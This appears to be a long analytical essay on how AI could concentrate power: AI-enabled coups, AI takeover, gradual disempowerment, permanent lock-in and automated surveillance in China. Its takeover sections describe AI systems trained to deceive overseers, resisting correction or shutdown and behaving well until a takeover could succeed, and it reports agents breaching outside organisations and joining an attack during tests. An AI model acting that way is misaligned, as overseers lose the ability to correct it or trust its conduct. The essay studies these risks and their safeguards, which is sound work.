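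A company or country that outgrew the rest of the world would probably start from a temporary monopoly on advanced AI. If a company produced 1 per cent of world output and grew by 30 per cent a year while the rest of the world grew by 3 per cent, it would produce half of world output after about 20 years and 99 per cent after about 40. Much depends on the lead lasting, because over such a period rivals could copy the company's technology and governments could tax it or break it up. Hadshar acknowledges many complications and thinks that only a well-coordinated effort with privileged access to the best technology could succeed.

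Political influence could shift sooner. If AI companies paid most taxes, a government would have less economic reason to look after its citizens. Elections might continue, but technology could change so much between them that votes had little effect on important decisions. The leader in AI might also reach space first and claim resources there that others couldn't take back, although Hadshar is unsure that being first would give it such an advantage.

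People could organise against any of this if they understood it in time. Hadshar calls anything that erodes that understanding, deliberately or not, "epistemic interference". Companies and officials may hide what their AI can do, and events may move too fast for people without the best AI to follow. AI advisers may also favour the companies that made them, either because developers trained them to or because no one checked them for bias. Someone with superior AI could also lobby each legislator individually, with personalised arguments and help with re-election.

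In her fictional example, the companies Apex and Paradox plan a merger that would give them control of 60 per cent of the computing power used for American AI. The president proposes blocking it. Official forecasts from AI systems built by Apex predict economic collapse and a Chinese lead if he does, and citizens who ask their own AI assistants hear that the merger is in the national interest. The proposal fails without anyone having broken into anything.

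Hadshar calls this the least studied of her mechanisms and doubts that it could concentrate power to an extreme degree on its own. People may already have good defences against persuasion. It matters mainly because of its effect on the other routes, which all depend on potential opponents noticing too late or failing to act together.

### What developers and governments should do

Davidson and colleagues want safeguards in place before AI can meaningfully help with a coup. They recommend that developers:

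- write rules against helping with coups into contracts with governments and into model specs, the documents that set out how a model should behave and that developers train it to follow
- have several independent groups test whether models keep to those rules
- audit models for secret loyalties, with access to the models' internal workings, training data and code
- secure their systems against tampering, including by their own senior executives
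- publish information about what their models can do, their model specs and how they use their computing power
- share advanced capabilities with several independent parties, so that no small group has them alone.

Governments should:

- require these measures through purchasing terms, regulation and legislation
- build enough technical expertise in the executive and the legislature to oversee developers
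- keep government AI out of partisan politics, buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup
- avoid merging AI development into one national project unless other risks make it necessary, and build protections against coups into any such project.

Much of the practical advice is about guarding against insiders. Different teams should control different stages of training, several people should review the code, and a developer should record a digital fingerprint of each finished model to make later changes detectable. Another suggestion is that companies avoid making helpful-only models at all.

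Buying from several military suppliers protects a state only if those suppliers are independent. If all of them use one company's AI to design their weapons, that company could compromise every system.

### How well does the case hold up?

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that AI will become very capable. Once AI exceeds human experts at hacking, strategy and weapons design, and robots can replace soldiers, it is fairly easy to see how a coup could need few human supporters. The coup report discusses AI that falls somewhat short of this in much less detail. Hadshar accepts that abilities such as persuasion may have a low ceiling, or that automated research may speed up progress too little for any developer to get far ahead. The coup report's reply is that highly capable AI is probable enough to prepare for, and that the rules will take time to write. That justifies modest precautions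 now, but it gives less support for burdensome ones.

A leader could also remove the safeguards on his way to power. Davidson and colleagues accept this but argue that he could not remove all of them alone. For instance, a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, and other powerful people would resist losing their share of oversight. Davidson and colleagues also think that many potential plotters are opportunists who would act only if success looked easy. A chief executive who never has a private helpful-only model may never ask one how to seize power. Safeguards that barely slow research are also harder to abolish on the pretext of efficiency.

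The point about opportunists is more convincing because it does not require anyone to stand up to the leader at the decisive moment. The point about contracts is weaker because a government that can't change a company's terms can try to punish the company for them, as the Department of War did when it moved to blacklist Anthropic.

Rivals and officials might also resist. Hadshar expects people who hold power, including voters and the media in democracies, to defend it if they can tell what is happening. Plotters may also hesitate to rely on AI that could turn on them. Davidson and colleagues agree that nobody is likely to attempt a coup with obviously unreliable AI, but a plotter might not recognise the danger, and his AI systems could help him take power and then take it from him.

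They hope that powerful people will agree on protections now, while none of them knows who will be able to seize control. They also argue that having several equally capable companies would not remove the danger, because an executive or official could still misuse his position. But resistance is much more likely to succeed when his opponents have comparable AI, since they could inspect his systems, find his hacks and recognise his propaganda. How large the leader's advantage would be and how long it would last is therefore the most important open question in the argument.

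Efforts to guard against a coup could also make one more likely. Hadshar warns that publicity about the risk may give ambitious people ideas, or persuade them to seize power before someone else does. More government oversight of AI companies would make it harder for a company executive to take over but could make it easier for a government official. She therefore favours work that is hard to misuse, such as alignment audits and transparency rules, over detailed descriptions of how a coup might succeed. *AI-Enabled Coups*, which she co-wrote, contains both kinds of work.

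## How could AI systems end up in control, and what would make any takeover permanent?

Someone who uses AI to stage a coup has to assume that the AI will hand over the power it wins. In an AI takeover, the AI keeps that power because it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Catastrophic-risk thinkers also describe a slower route, in which people lose influence without anyone seizing power. Many of them think any of these outcomes could last as long as civilisation does, which is their main reason for considering them more serious than ordinary tyranny.

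### From unintended goals to control

Developers shape a model's goals through training rather than writing them into its code. They reward some outputs over others, which strengthens whatever tendencies earned the reward. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, describes two ways this could go wrong. People reward a model for appearing helpful and honest, so once it knows more than they do, they may increasingly reward it for tricking them into overrating its work. Developers may also train future systems largely on games, programming and research tasks that a computer scores automatically. Such scores favour drives to make constant progress, use resources well and finish on time, but not kindness or honesty.

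An AI system is more useful when it can run code, spend money and use other people's computers, so companies have a reason to let it do all three. A system that pursues a long-term goal has a reason to resist correction, since it would probably achieve less of that goal if its developers retrained it or switched it off.

Such a system would not necessarily act on that reason immediately. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* assumes that an AI will rationally attempt a takeover only if it sees a realistic chance of success. Until then, it does better by behaving as its developers wish. A test alone may therefore not distinguish a system that shares their aims from one that is waiting for such a chance, since both could behave well.

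AI agents have already gone beyond what their developers authorised. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. In August, METR, which tests AI systems, reported that hundreds of OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them, so the attack is evidence of agents breaking limits to do well at a task, not of agents seeking power.

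### Losing influence without a seizure of power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control to AI systems even if none of those systems has hidden aims. Economies, states and cultures, it argues, have served people reasonably well because they have needed people to function. Voting, strikes and boycotts give people some deliberate control, but in the paper's view more of their influence comes from this dependence, which is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

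In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of economic output, and for over a century about 60 per cent of output has gone to pay for labour. Shops sell what people want because people have money, which most of them earn by doing useful work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and workers moved to other tasks. AI could take over those too. Firms that insisted on human oversight would then lose business to firms that did not, and workers would have less reason to learn skills that AI would soon match.

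States depend on people for taxes, soldiers, officials and everyday compliance with the law. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly's argument that this dependence pushed states towards more responsive institutions. Governments that needed educated workers built schools, and those that needed willing soldiers had a reason to extend political rights. That dependence would weaken if states could rely on taxes from AI companies, as Hadshar also warns, or if AI did most of the administration. Elections could continue while AI systems drafted laws too complex for voters, or even politicians, to understand.

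A less familiar argument is that AI could remove a limit on how destructive a culture's ideas can become. A belief that ruins the people who hold it tends to disappear with them, but AI systems could create and pass on ideas without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues cite one small precedent. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile, manipulative persona called Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about it, their accounts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' systems.

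Using one of these systems to protect another can leave people with less influence. For example, a government could prevent poverty by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on their work, so they would have less leverage over it. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system do what its designers want is not enough. A company's AI can faithfully raise profits, and a ministry's AI can faithfully cut costs, while people lose their say over both institutions.

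Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible results and count both as a loss of humanity's potential. In the milder one, people grow richer but make fewer and fewer of the important decisions. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities become unaffordable. A voter might reasonably accept the first but would reject the second.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This assumption matters in Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, where wages rise while AI automates the first tasks and collapse only shortly before it can do every task. If progress stopped partway, workers might end up better paid than before.

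The claim about dependence is also too strong as a general rule. Retired people supply little labour, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Elections can therefore protect people with little economic leverage. It is less clear whether they would still do so if nearly everyone lacked that leverage, because today's pensioners live among workers, soldiers and officials on whom the state still depends.

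### How dictatorships end

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the main case for permanence in *AGI and Lock-in*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people do. They say a feature of the world is locked in once an event has greatly reduced the range of ways that feature could turn out in the long run. Society can still change within that range.

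Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, gives a central example of how control could become permanent. In it, one government, company or alliance dominates the world and wants its constitution to last indefinitely. It trains an AGI with the goal of enforcing that constitution and gives it control of the police and army. The regime stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no single attack can destroy it. Because the versions in use will change as they learn, the regime regularly reloads the original to check them. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

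Past dictatorships ended when the ruler died, a successor changed course, supporters defected, the population revolted, foreigners defeated the regime or its economy failed. AI would prevent some of these endings more effectively than others.

Death is the simplest way a ruler's control ends. MacAskill gives the example of Mary I, who had Protestants burned and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later, her successor, Elizabeth I, outlawed the Mass. Software does not age, so an AGI enforcing Mary's rules could have kept doing so after she died. MacAskill also imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer or training an AGI to imitate him closely, and suggests that AI-driven technology could stop people ageing. These possibilities are all speculative, but the constitution's argument does not depend on any of them.

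Succession is harder, because the regime has to pass its values on exactly. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose designers can choose their preferences, and he thinks parents or rulers may eventually be able to choose children's preferences too. Choosing an AI's preferences requires a reliable way to give it the goals one intends. An AI takeover happens because developers lack one, so a human dictatorship that lasts forever depends on solving the same technical problem. An AI in power would also face this problem each time it built a more capable successor.

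Defection depends on whether AI systems stay loyal to a leader. In the Stalin example, copies of him fill the Politburo, the police and the army, leaving nobody with different interests. Copies that did different jobs for decades might still come to disagree, which is one reason to check them against an original.

Revolt becomes difficult if the state can identify and stop protesters before they organise. MacAskill suggests that a dictator would eventually not even need surveillance, because the population would consist of beings he had designed to approve of him. This could take generations, and the regime would first have to keep power over the people alive at the time of the takeover, who would have their own opinions.

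The argument is weakest on foreign defeat. A regime that controlled the whole world would have no foreign enemies, but any other regime would need defenders to have a lasting advantage over attackers. MacAskill acknowledges that past defensive advantages, such as castles and trenches, were temporary. He thinks space could be different, because whoever settled a star system first might be able to hold it indefinitely. Nobody knows whether that is true, and a regime on Earth would have to survive long enough to settle other star systems.

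Economic failure often affects rulers because people go hungry or stop working. Kulveit and colleagues note that societies have eventually collapsed when they failed to meet basic human needs. An economy run by machines could keep going while people starved, so this limit would disappear. Bad planning could still ruin such an economy, but MacAskill expects advanced AI to predict and prevent most errors. He also expects technological upheaval to end once society has invented nearly everything it can.

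### Whether the risk keeps falling

A ruler would not need all these protections at once. MacAskill imagines leaders who can very probably keep power for 10 years. They use that time to secure another 20 years, and those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

A regime has a good chance of never ending only if its risk of losing power shrinks from term to term. Suppose the leaders have a 95 per cent chance of staying in power through each term. If every term lasts ten years, their chance of still being in power drops below half after 14 terms, or 140 years. If the first term lasts ten years and each later term is twice as long as the one before, 14 terms take about 164,000 years, but the chance still falls towards zero as the terms go on. If the risk starts at 5 per cent and halves with each term, the regime has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting for ever.

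Critics can therefore accept that AI would help a dictator and still doubt that the risk would keep shrinking. The historical record seems to support them, since institutions have always decayed. MacAskill replies that society could be like a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles in one slot, and that people may soon overcome the limits, such as death, that have kept society changing. The roulette comparison shows that constant change can end, but gives no reason to think that society's will.

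His example of a lasting institution is also ambiguous. He suggests that the American founders may have locked in some of their values, which have survived for over 250 years "in modified but recognisable form". Those modifications include the abolition of slavery, so a constitution can last while life under it changes greatly. An enforcer that had to apply old rules to new situations might bring about similar changes without anyone rebelling.

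Rivals might also catch up. MacAskill expects even a small lead in AI to become decisive, because AI that improves AI would accelerate progress. But if progress were steadier, competitors could copy the leader's methods, as they often do today.

MacAskill treats the ability to redesign oneself and one's successors as a source of stability, but a reader commenting on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* thinks it would make society less stable. Both could be right under different conditions. A single ruler who wanted permanence would use this ability to preserve his values, while many competing groups would use it to gain an advantage, and their values could drift quickly as a result. Checking successors against an original copy would help prevent drift only while the original could still understand them, which becomes less likely as they grow more capable.

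Supporters of the idea have admitted some of these weaknesses. Holden Karnofsky, who argued in a series of essays that AI could make this the most important century in history, called his own discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in "most important century"* on Cold Takes. He had linked to informal notes by Riedel, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*. MacAskill says he is not confident that the events he describes will happen. His personal estimate is that this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future could be, so he is not claiming that the future is about to be fixed.

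Even a regime that eventually ended could be much worse than earlier ones. If AI removed only the threats of a ruler's death and supporters' defection, a dictatorship that might have lasted 30 years could last for centuries, and no court could compensate the people who had lived and died under it.

### Human takeover and AI takeover compared

Both kinds of takeover need AI that is far more capable than people, controls weapons or the economy, and is not subject to public control. They differ in whose goals the AI serves. In a note he describes as rough, Davidson leans towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad.

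He first compares the average AI with the average person. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward AI only for good conduct and can watch it much more closely. In early 2025 he wrote that current models were already more patient, honest and selfless than people. He concludes that the average AI would make a better ruler than the average person, but accepts that this is the wrong comparison because only some people and some AI systems would seize power.

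People who seize power are more likely to be narcissistic or ruthless, and may be sadistic or vengeful. An AI takeover would mean that training had failed badly, but Davidson thinks the failure might be limited. Developers might have taught the system decent values but failed to make it accept correction, in which case it could rule by force and still care about human welfare. He also expects an AI that seized power to make fewer catastrophic mistakes than a human ruler, unless the human followed AI advice.

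Davidson's argument gives good reason to fear a human dictator but much less reason to feel reassured about an AI one, because it depends heavily on whether good conduct in today's models reflects their values. He acknowledges that training rewards models for appearing nice, and he worries that systems trained mainly on automatically scored tasks might use the future for something almost worthless to people. A commenter on the forum version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalls that researchers who discussed the question earlier concluded that human takeover was probably better.

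Some researchers argue that a coup carried out with AI would also make it easier for the AI to take over. A plotter has to hide his plan from most people or overcome their resistance, so he can't recruit many of them to supervise his AI. He has to give it weapons, let it work in secret, remove safeguards that might stop him, and trust it to obey. If its goals differ from his, it is then well placed to keep the power it has seized.

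Others reply that a coup would be evidence against AI takeover, because an AI that could have kept power but gave it to the plotter has shown that it follows instructions. The victor might also end the domestic race that pushes companies to cut corners on safety. Neither point is conclusive. An AI with its own aims might obey a human ruler for several years because he was useful in foreign negotiations, then stop, and competition with other countries could continue after the domestic race ended.

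## Does AI remove the need for people to carry out repression?

Digital-rights groups and catastrophic-risk thinkers both assume that repression has been limited because rulers have needed people to inform on their neighbours, read the files, make the arrests and, as a last resort, fire on a crowd. Those people cost money, get tired, leak documents and sometimes refuse. If AI can do their work, a government can repress more people for less money and with fewer chances for anyone to object.

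### Two limits on a ruler: money and refusal

The version of the argument based on money is older. *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance*, a report for the ACLU (Stanley, 2019), starts with security cameras. An industry count from 2014 implies that the United States had around 40 million of them, but hardly anyone watched the recordings. Experts at the Justice Department had advised that most people's attention falls well below an acceptable level after 20 minutes of watching a monitor. Collecting video had become cheap, but having people watch it was still expensive, so a person on camera could usually expect nobody to notice.

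Stanley predicted that AI would make watching as cheap as recording, and he compared the change to water freezing, where a few more degrees of cooling produce something different in kind. For example, he imagined an official giving the cameras a list of the administration's enemies and asking for every clip of them kissing someone. When the report appeared, the security writer Bruce Schneier likewise argued in *AI Has Made Video Surveillance Automated and Terrifying* that computers can watch all the video without distraction, fatigue, training or pay.

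Forethought's coup report focuses more on the possibility that people will refuse a leader's orders, which an AI workforce loyal to him would remove. Davidson and colleagues add that the leader could later replace even the supporters who had helped him take power.

Anthropic's chief executive holds both versions of this argument. He writes that current autocracies "are limited in how repressive they can be" because they need humans to carry out orders. Magee, a writer for The Health Care Blog, quotes this sentence from the essay on AI risk that the ACLU and CDT also quoted in their brief.

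If money is the main limit on repression, AI matters as soon as it can do surveillance cheaply, even if it does it badly. If the main limit is people refusing to carry out repression, cheap surveillance changes much less, because the people most likely to stop a ruler are the ones holding the weapons.

### What it would cost to read everyone's messages

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, is the usual example of surveillance carried out by people. Historians commonly estimate that in 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff and between 170,000 and 190,000 informers, in a country of 16.4 million people. That is roughly one staff member for every 180 citizens, or one staff member or informer for every 60.

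A language model could do part of this work. Developers charge by the token, a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes. Prices differ widely between models, so the calculation below assumes a round $1 per million tokens. It also assumes an amount of text and rounds the population to 16 million.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text per person | 50 messages a day, 20 words each | 1,000 words a day |
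| Tokens per person | Four tokens for every three words, plus instructions to the model and a short verdict | About 2,000 tokens a day |
| Whole country | 16 million people | 32 billion tokens a day |
| Whole year | 365 days | 11.7 trillion tokens |
| Cost | $1 per million tokens | $11.7 million a year |

That comes to 73 cents per citizen per year. If each of the Stasi's 91,000 staff cost $30,000 a year in today's money, the wage bill would be $2.7 billion, more than 200 times the cost of the reading. Even with ten times as much text and a price ten times higher, the reading would cost about $1.2 billion, less than half the wage bill.

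The comparison overstates AI's advantage, however, because Stasi officers also interrogated prisoners, checked passports and spied abroad. The figure also leaves out the cost of getting the messages. A state would have to compel telephone and messaging companies to hand them over, or break into phones when the messages are encrypted.

Checking the model's output for mistakes would cost far more than the tokens. Suppose 1,600 citizens, one in 10,000, are organising protests, and the model catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other people. Its list for the day would contain 1,440 organisers and about 16,000 other people, so about eleven of every twelve names would be wrong. If an officer needed an hour to check each name, clearing one day's list would take almost 2,200 officers working eight-hour shifts. If the state skipped the checks, most of the people it arrested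 would not be organisers.

Rulers have their own reasons to care about that. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) reviews research finding that indiscriminate repression deters people less than targeted repression and can provoke a backlash. Staying quiet offers no protection if the innocent are as likely to go to prison as the guilty.

East Germany's regime also collapsed despite knowing who its opponents were. The Stasi had informers inside the opposition groups, yet about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989, past thousands of police and soldiers who had prepared to stop them. Nobody gave the order to attack, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. Historians give several reasons for the collapse, including Moscow's unwillingness to rescue the regime, but a lack of information about its opponents is hardly one of them.

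### What surveillance has done in China

The best evidence on how these systems change a police state comes from China. Two studies compare hundreds of prefectures or thousands of counties that acquired surveillance technology at different times.

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether local governments buy face recognition in response to unrest, and whether it works. They identified 9,267 protests, demands and threats in news reports between 2014 and 2020, and matched them with 28,023 contracts that police and other security bodies signed with face-recognition companies. One 2018 contract, from a police department in Heilongjiang province, required a system covering at least 30 million people.

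When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it normally varies), security agencies' purchases of face recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, which suggests that officials were reacting to it.

Testing whether the technology works is harder, because places with many protests buy more of it. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects how likely protests are but is outside police control. The same protest-friendly weather led to less unrest where the police already owned more face recognition. An increase of one standard deviation in face recognition reduced the effect of such weather by a quarter, and a combined increase in face recognition and high-resolution cameras reduced it by half. Cameras alone made no difference, which supports Stanley's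 claim that attention was the scarce resource.

The estimate of a quarter is not very precise, since two of the study's four versions of the test are statistically significant only at the weakest conventional level. Officials who buy more AI may also suppress more news, which would make unrest appear to fall. This explanation is somewhat less likely because the pattern was similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive censors consider them. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside the security services had no comparable effect.

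The study also tests the manpower premise directly. One year after buying face recognition, police departments hired significantly fewer new officers, and a larger share of the recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols. This is the clearest sign that AI already replaces some police labour. But the finding concerns new recruits and does not show whether the remaining officers would obey an order they found repugnant. Beraja and colleagues also caution that China's political stability does not rest primarily on AI.

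Xu looked at an earlier and broader system called the Golden Shield, which links police databases, identity checks and internet monitoring. If a blacklisted petitioner books a train ticket to Beijing, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop him. Xu's argument starts from the premise that people hide their opinions from all dictators. A ruler who can't tell committed opponents from mildly unhappy citizens has to keep the mildly unhappy content, for instance with public services, so that the committed opponents can't raise a crowd. Once he can identify the committed opponents, he can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

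About 40 prefectures had finished the first phase of the system by 2005, while about 280 took longer. Spending on police, prosecutors and courts then grew between 3.6 and 11.6 per cent more in counties that had the system, depending on the statistical method. The second phase added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties. Using a database of 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017, Xu found about 0.1 more arrests per county per year in the pilot counties. The average was 0.13, and Xu describes the increase as almost a doubling.

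Welfare and agricultural spending grew more slowly in the counties with surveillance. The shortfall was about 60 per cent larger than the extra security spending, so money moved to security cannot explain all of it. This gives some support to the fear behind gradual disempowerment, that a state which depends less on its citizens' goodwill will do less for them. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the first phase consisted mostly of databases and identity scanners, and local security budgets also pay for ordinary crime-fighting.

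Surveillance was associated with higher security spending in Xu's study and fewer police recruits in the other, but these results can both be true. Security spending also covers prosecutors and courts, which have more work when surveillance finds more people to arrest, even if fewer officers patrol the streets. The periods also differ, since Xu's spending data end in 2007 and the face-recognition contracts date from 2013 to 2019. The spending result is a reason to doubt that AI will shrink the whole apparatus of repression, because easier detection can increase the demand for arrests, prosecutions and trials.

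The effects may also fade. Chen and Zhan's *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* argues from Chinese evidence that monitoring makes people obey everyday rules because they regulate themselves and watch one another. It adds that this effect weakens as people get used to being monitored and reassess the risk of disobeying. By 2017, arrests in Xu's pilot counties had fallen back to the level of other counties. The police may have run out of dissidents to arrest, or the dissidents may have learned to hide, but the data can't distinguish these explanations.

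Rulers can also benefit when people get used to surveillance. Xu's later research, summarised in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), drew on experiments, a national survey and the aftermath of the 2015 Tianjin explosion. It found that digital surveillance and human informers both deter political participation. Because digital surveillance is less intrusive, it can spread quickly without much public resistance.

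### Watching, deciding and using force

AI has gone further in replacing people in surveillance than in other parts of repression. In 2019 Stanley reported that computers had trouble recognising the same pedestrian on two different cameras, which human guards find easy. Seven years later, Ball thought only policy and budgets stood in the way of automated surveillance. People still choose what to search for, and a conversation in a kitchen with no phone in the room is as private as it was in 1989, unless someone present is an informer.

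AI only partly replaces people in deciding whom to target. Software can flag a suspect, but an official normally signs the warrant, revokes the visa or puts the name on the blacklist. When the list is long, the signature can become a formality, because an officer with a few seconds per name has the right to refuse but no time to find a reason.

Governments can punish opponents without using police. In 2004 Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela identified several million voters who had tried to remove him from office and distributed their names through the bureaucracy in an easy-to-use program called Maisanta. Xu cites research finding that people on the list afterwards earned 5 per cent less and that their employment rate fell by 1.3 percentage points. Ordinary officials still had to look people up and act on what they found. Software that automatically refused licences or benefits would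 not need their cooperation.

Almost everywhere, people still do the work of using force, such as making arrests and guarding prisons. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate and that mass production could bring this below $1, but they add that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at physical tasks. A ruler would gain little from a cheap robot that can't climb stairs and restrain someone who resists.

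Refusal by soldiers and police therefore remains a real check today, but AI can weaken it without replacing any soldiers. Soldiers are most likely to refuse when ordered to shoot at a large crowd that may include their relatives. An order for two officers to arrest one organiser at home, weeks earlier, is much easier to obey. Xu expects digital surveillance to make rulers less reliant on troops for this reason, which would also lower the risk that the army overthrows them. If that is right, the refusal argument applies long before robot armies exist, and the catastrophic-risk account depends less on distant technology than it assumes.

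### New people to depend on, and new ways to fail

A ruler who replaces informers with software comes to depend on the people who build and maintain it. An engineer can refuse to work, leak information or quietly disable part of the system, and one administrator with the right access may do more damage than many reluctant patrolmen. Foreign suppliers are another weak point. Chinese political prisoners have sued the American company Cisco over its part in China's Golden Shield, which used Cisco's networking equipment.

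The leverage this gives engineers depends on how many suppliers there are and what they want. In China, 1,095 face-recognition companies had won at least one security contract, so a police department could replace a reluctant one. Companies also benefited from cooperating. Two years after their first contract from a place with recent unrest, they had produced about 49 per cent more software products, including commercial ones, and were three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues see a cycle in which unrest leads to government spending that improves AI, which then helps to suppress unrest. There are also far fewer engineers than informers, so a government can more easily pay them generously and watch them closely.

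Opponents can also try to defeat the system. They can leave their phones at home, use code words or cover their faces, and computer vision has long struggled with people who are partly hidden from the camera. They can also flood the system with false leads. In the East German example, if one citizen in a hundred deliberately wrote something suspicious each day, the model would report another 160,000 names, and checking them all would take 20,000 officers. Flooding works only if many people take the risk together, which surveillance discourages.

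As people fear the system more, they also write less honestly, so a ruler learns less by reading their messages. Xu thinks governments can limit this by keeping repression quiet and making an example of only a few people. Better models may also notice evasions that older software missed. The philosopher Seth Lazar told Ball that liberal rights currently survive only through "the good fortune of incompetence". That is too strong where courts still enforce those rights, as *Chatrie* shows, but it is a fair warning against relying on error to protect them.

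### Legal limits or AI that refuses

The two camps propose different safeguards in response. Stanley wants lawmakers to ban automated video analysis for mass surveillance and restrict its other uses, while allowing harmless ones such as alerting lifeguards to a drowning swimmer. Forethought wants AI that follows the law and refuses to help with a coup, so that AI itself would provide the check that human officials used to provide.

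A legal limit applies today to the kind of labour that AI already does well. It also protects people when nobody in the agency is troubled by surveilling them. But it works only if the government obeys it.

Refusal by AI would still work if the courts were powerless, provided the system's developers had trained it well and nobody had altered it. But refusing unlawful orders does not prevent harm from lawful ones. In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, a company's managers reject wider ethical rules as bad for productivity and replace its senior engineers with AI that follows any legal instruction. The AI will then carry out unethical but legal requests, including some that could help with a coup later.

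A rights lawyer could make the same complaint about much smaller matters. The agencies that buy location data maintain that the purchases are legal, so an AI that accepted their reading of the law would run the search on a protester's phone. Edward Snowden leaked documents about surveillance that the government's lawyers had approved, and a court later ruled against one of the programmes. Human refusal has been valuable partly because people sometimes refuse before a judge agrees with them. Giving AI the same freedom would create a different danger, because an AI that overrides its government's reading of the law whenever it disagrees is close to the uncontrolled system that the AI takeover account describes.

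Amodei partly agrees with both sides. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he considers mass surveillance and mass propaganda against a country's own population always illegitimate, and he favours new civil-liberties legislation or even a constitutional amendment, which the ACLU could also demand. He thinks democracies may need autonomous weapons for defence, but worries that too few people would have their "fingers on the button". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he asks for AI regulation more generally to be limited until there is stronger evidence of danger.

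His concern about fingers on the button suggests keeping people in the chain of command, even where machines could do the job more cheaply. Human refusal is harder to overcome than refusal trained into an AI. If 10,000 soldiers refuse to obey, a ruler has to find 10,000 others, and word will spread. If an AI system refuses, whoever controls its training can change it and send the new version to every machine at once.

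## Which is the more likely source of danger: governments, companies or AI systems?

A head of government or a company's chief executive could control an AI system's training. If the training fails, the system may obey neither. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates how likely the danger is to come from a head of government and how likely it is to come from a chief executive. The essay appeared on 26 November 2026 in Forethought's newsletter and, under the username nonplus, on the forum LessWrong.

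### The November 2026 estimate

nonplus puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 per cent. This assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds people at most intellectual tasks, arrives this century. It also assumes that developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

Heads of government play a part in more than half of that 23 per cent. In one of the two largest routes, an autocracy pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI. In the other, a democratic leader forms an alliance with a top AI company. Routes in which a company leader acts without a head of government add up to about 8 per cent. nonplus rates them lower mainly because officials in the company's home country could notice its growing power and block it.

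These figures leave 11.5 to 15 percentage points for routes that involve a head of government. That makes heads of government a bigger danger than company leaders acting alone, but less than twice as big, a modest gap given how uncertain the numbers are.

The numbers combine nonplus's direct guesses with a simple model whose inputs are guesses about smaller questions. For example, someone using this kind of model might give a leader a 50 per cent chance of getting the necessary AI, a 30 per cent chance of then trying to take over, and a 40 per cent chance of succeeding, which multiply to 6 per cent. Raising each guess by ten percentage points doubles the result to 12 per cent. Such a model helps its author to be consistent but adds no evidence, and nonplus warns that the ranges are wide.

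### Adding the conditions back

If a reader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that both conditions hold, the chance that they hold and a tiny group takes control is half of 23 per cent, or 11.5 per cent. The chance of takeover by routes that involve only a company leader falls to about 4 per cent.

The risk of a lasting takeover is larger than that, because a group might manage it with AI that falls short of superintelligence, and a superintelligence that developers failed to align might take control itself. The likelihood of the second depends on why the reader chose 50 per cent. The table compares two readers who chose that figure for different reasons, and assumes for illustration that half of all unaligned superintelligences would take over.

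| | Doubts that superintelligence will come | Doubts that developers will align it |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence arrives this century | 60% | 90% |
| Developers align it, if it arrives | 83% | 56% |
| Both conditions hold | 50% | 50% |
| A tiny group takes control | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| Unaligned superintelligence arrives | 10% | 40% |
| AI takes control | 5% | 20% |

The first reader should worry more about people, and the second more about AI. nonplus's essay assumes alignment has succeeded, so it cannot be used to tell which reader is right.

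Some writers on catastrophic risk are far more pessimistic than the second reader. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) presents the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. Someone who was certain that superintelligence would come, and gave alignment a 5 per cent chance of succeeding, would put nonplus's scenario at about 1 per cent.

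Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, also ranks AI takeover higher. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he puts the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses.

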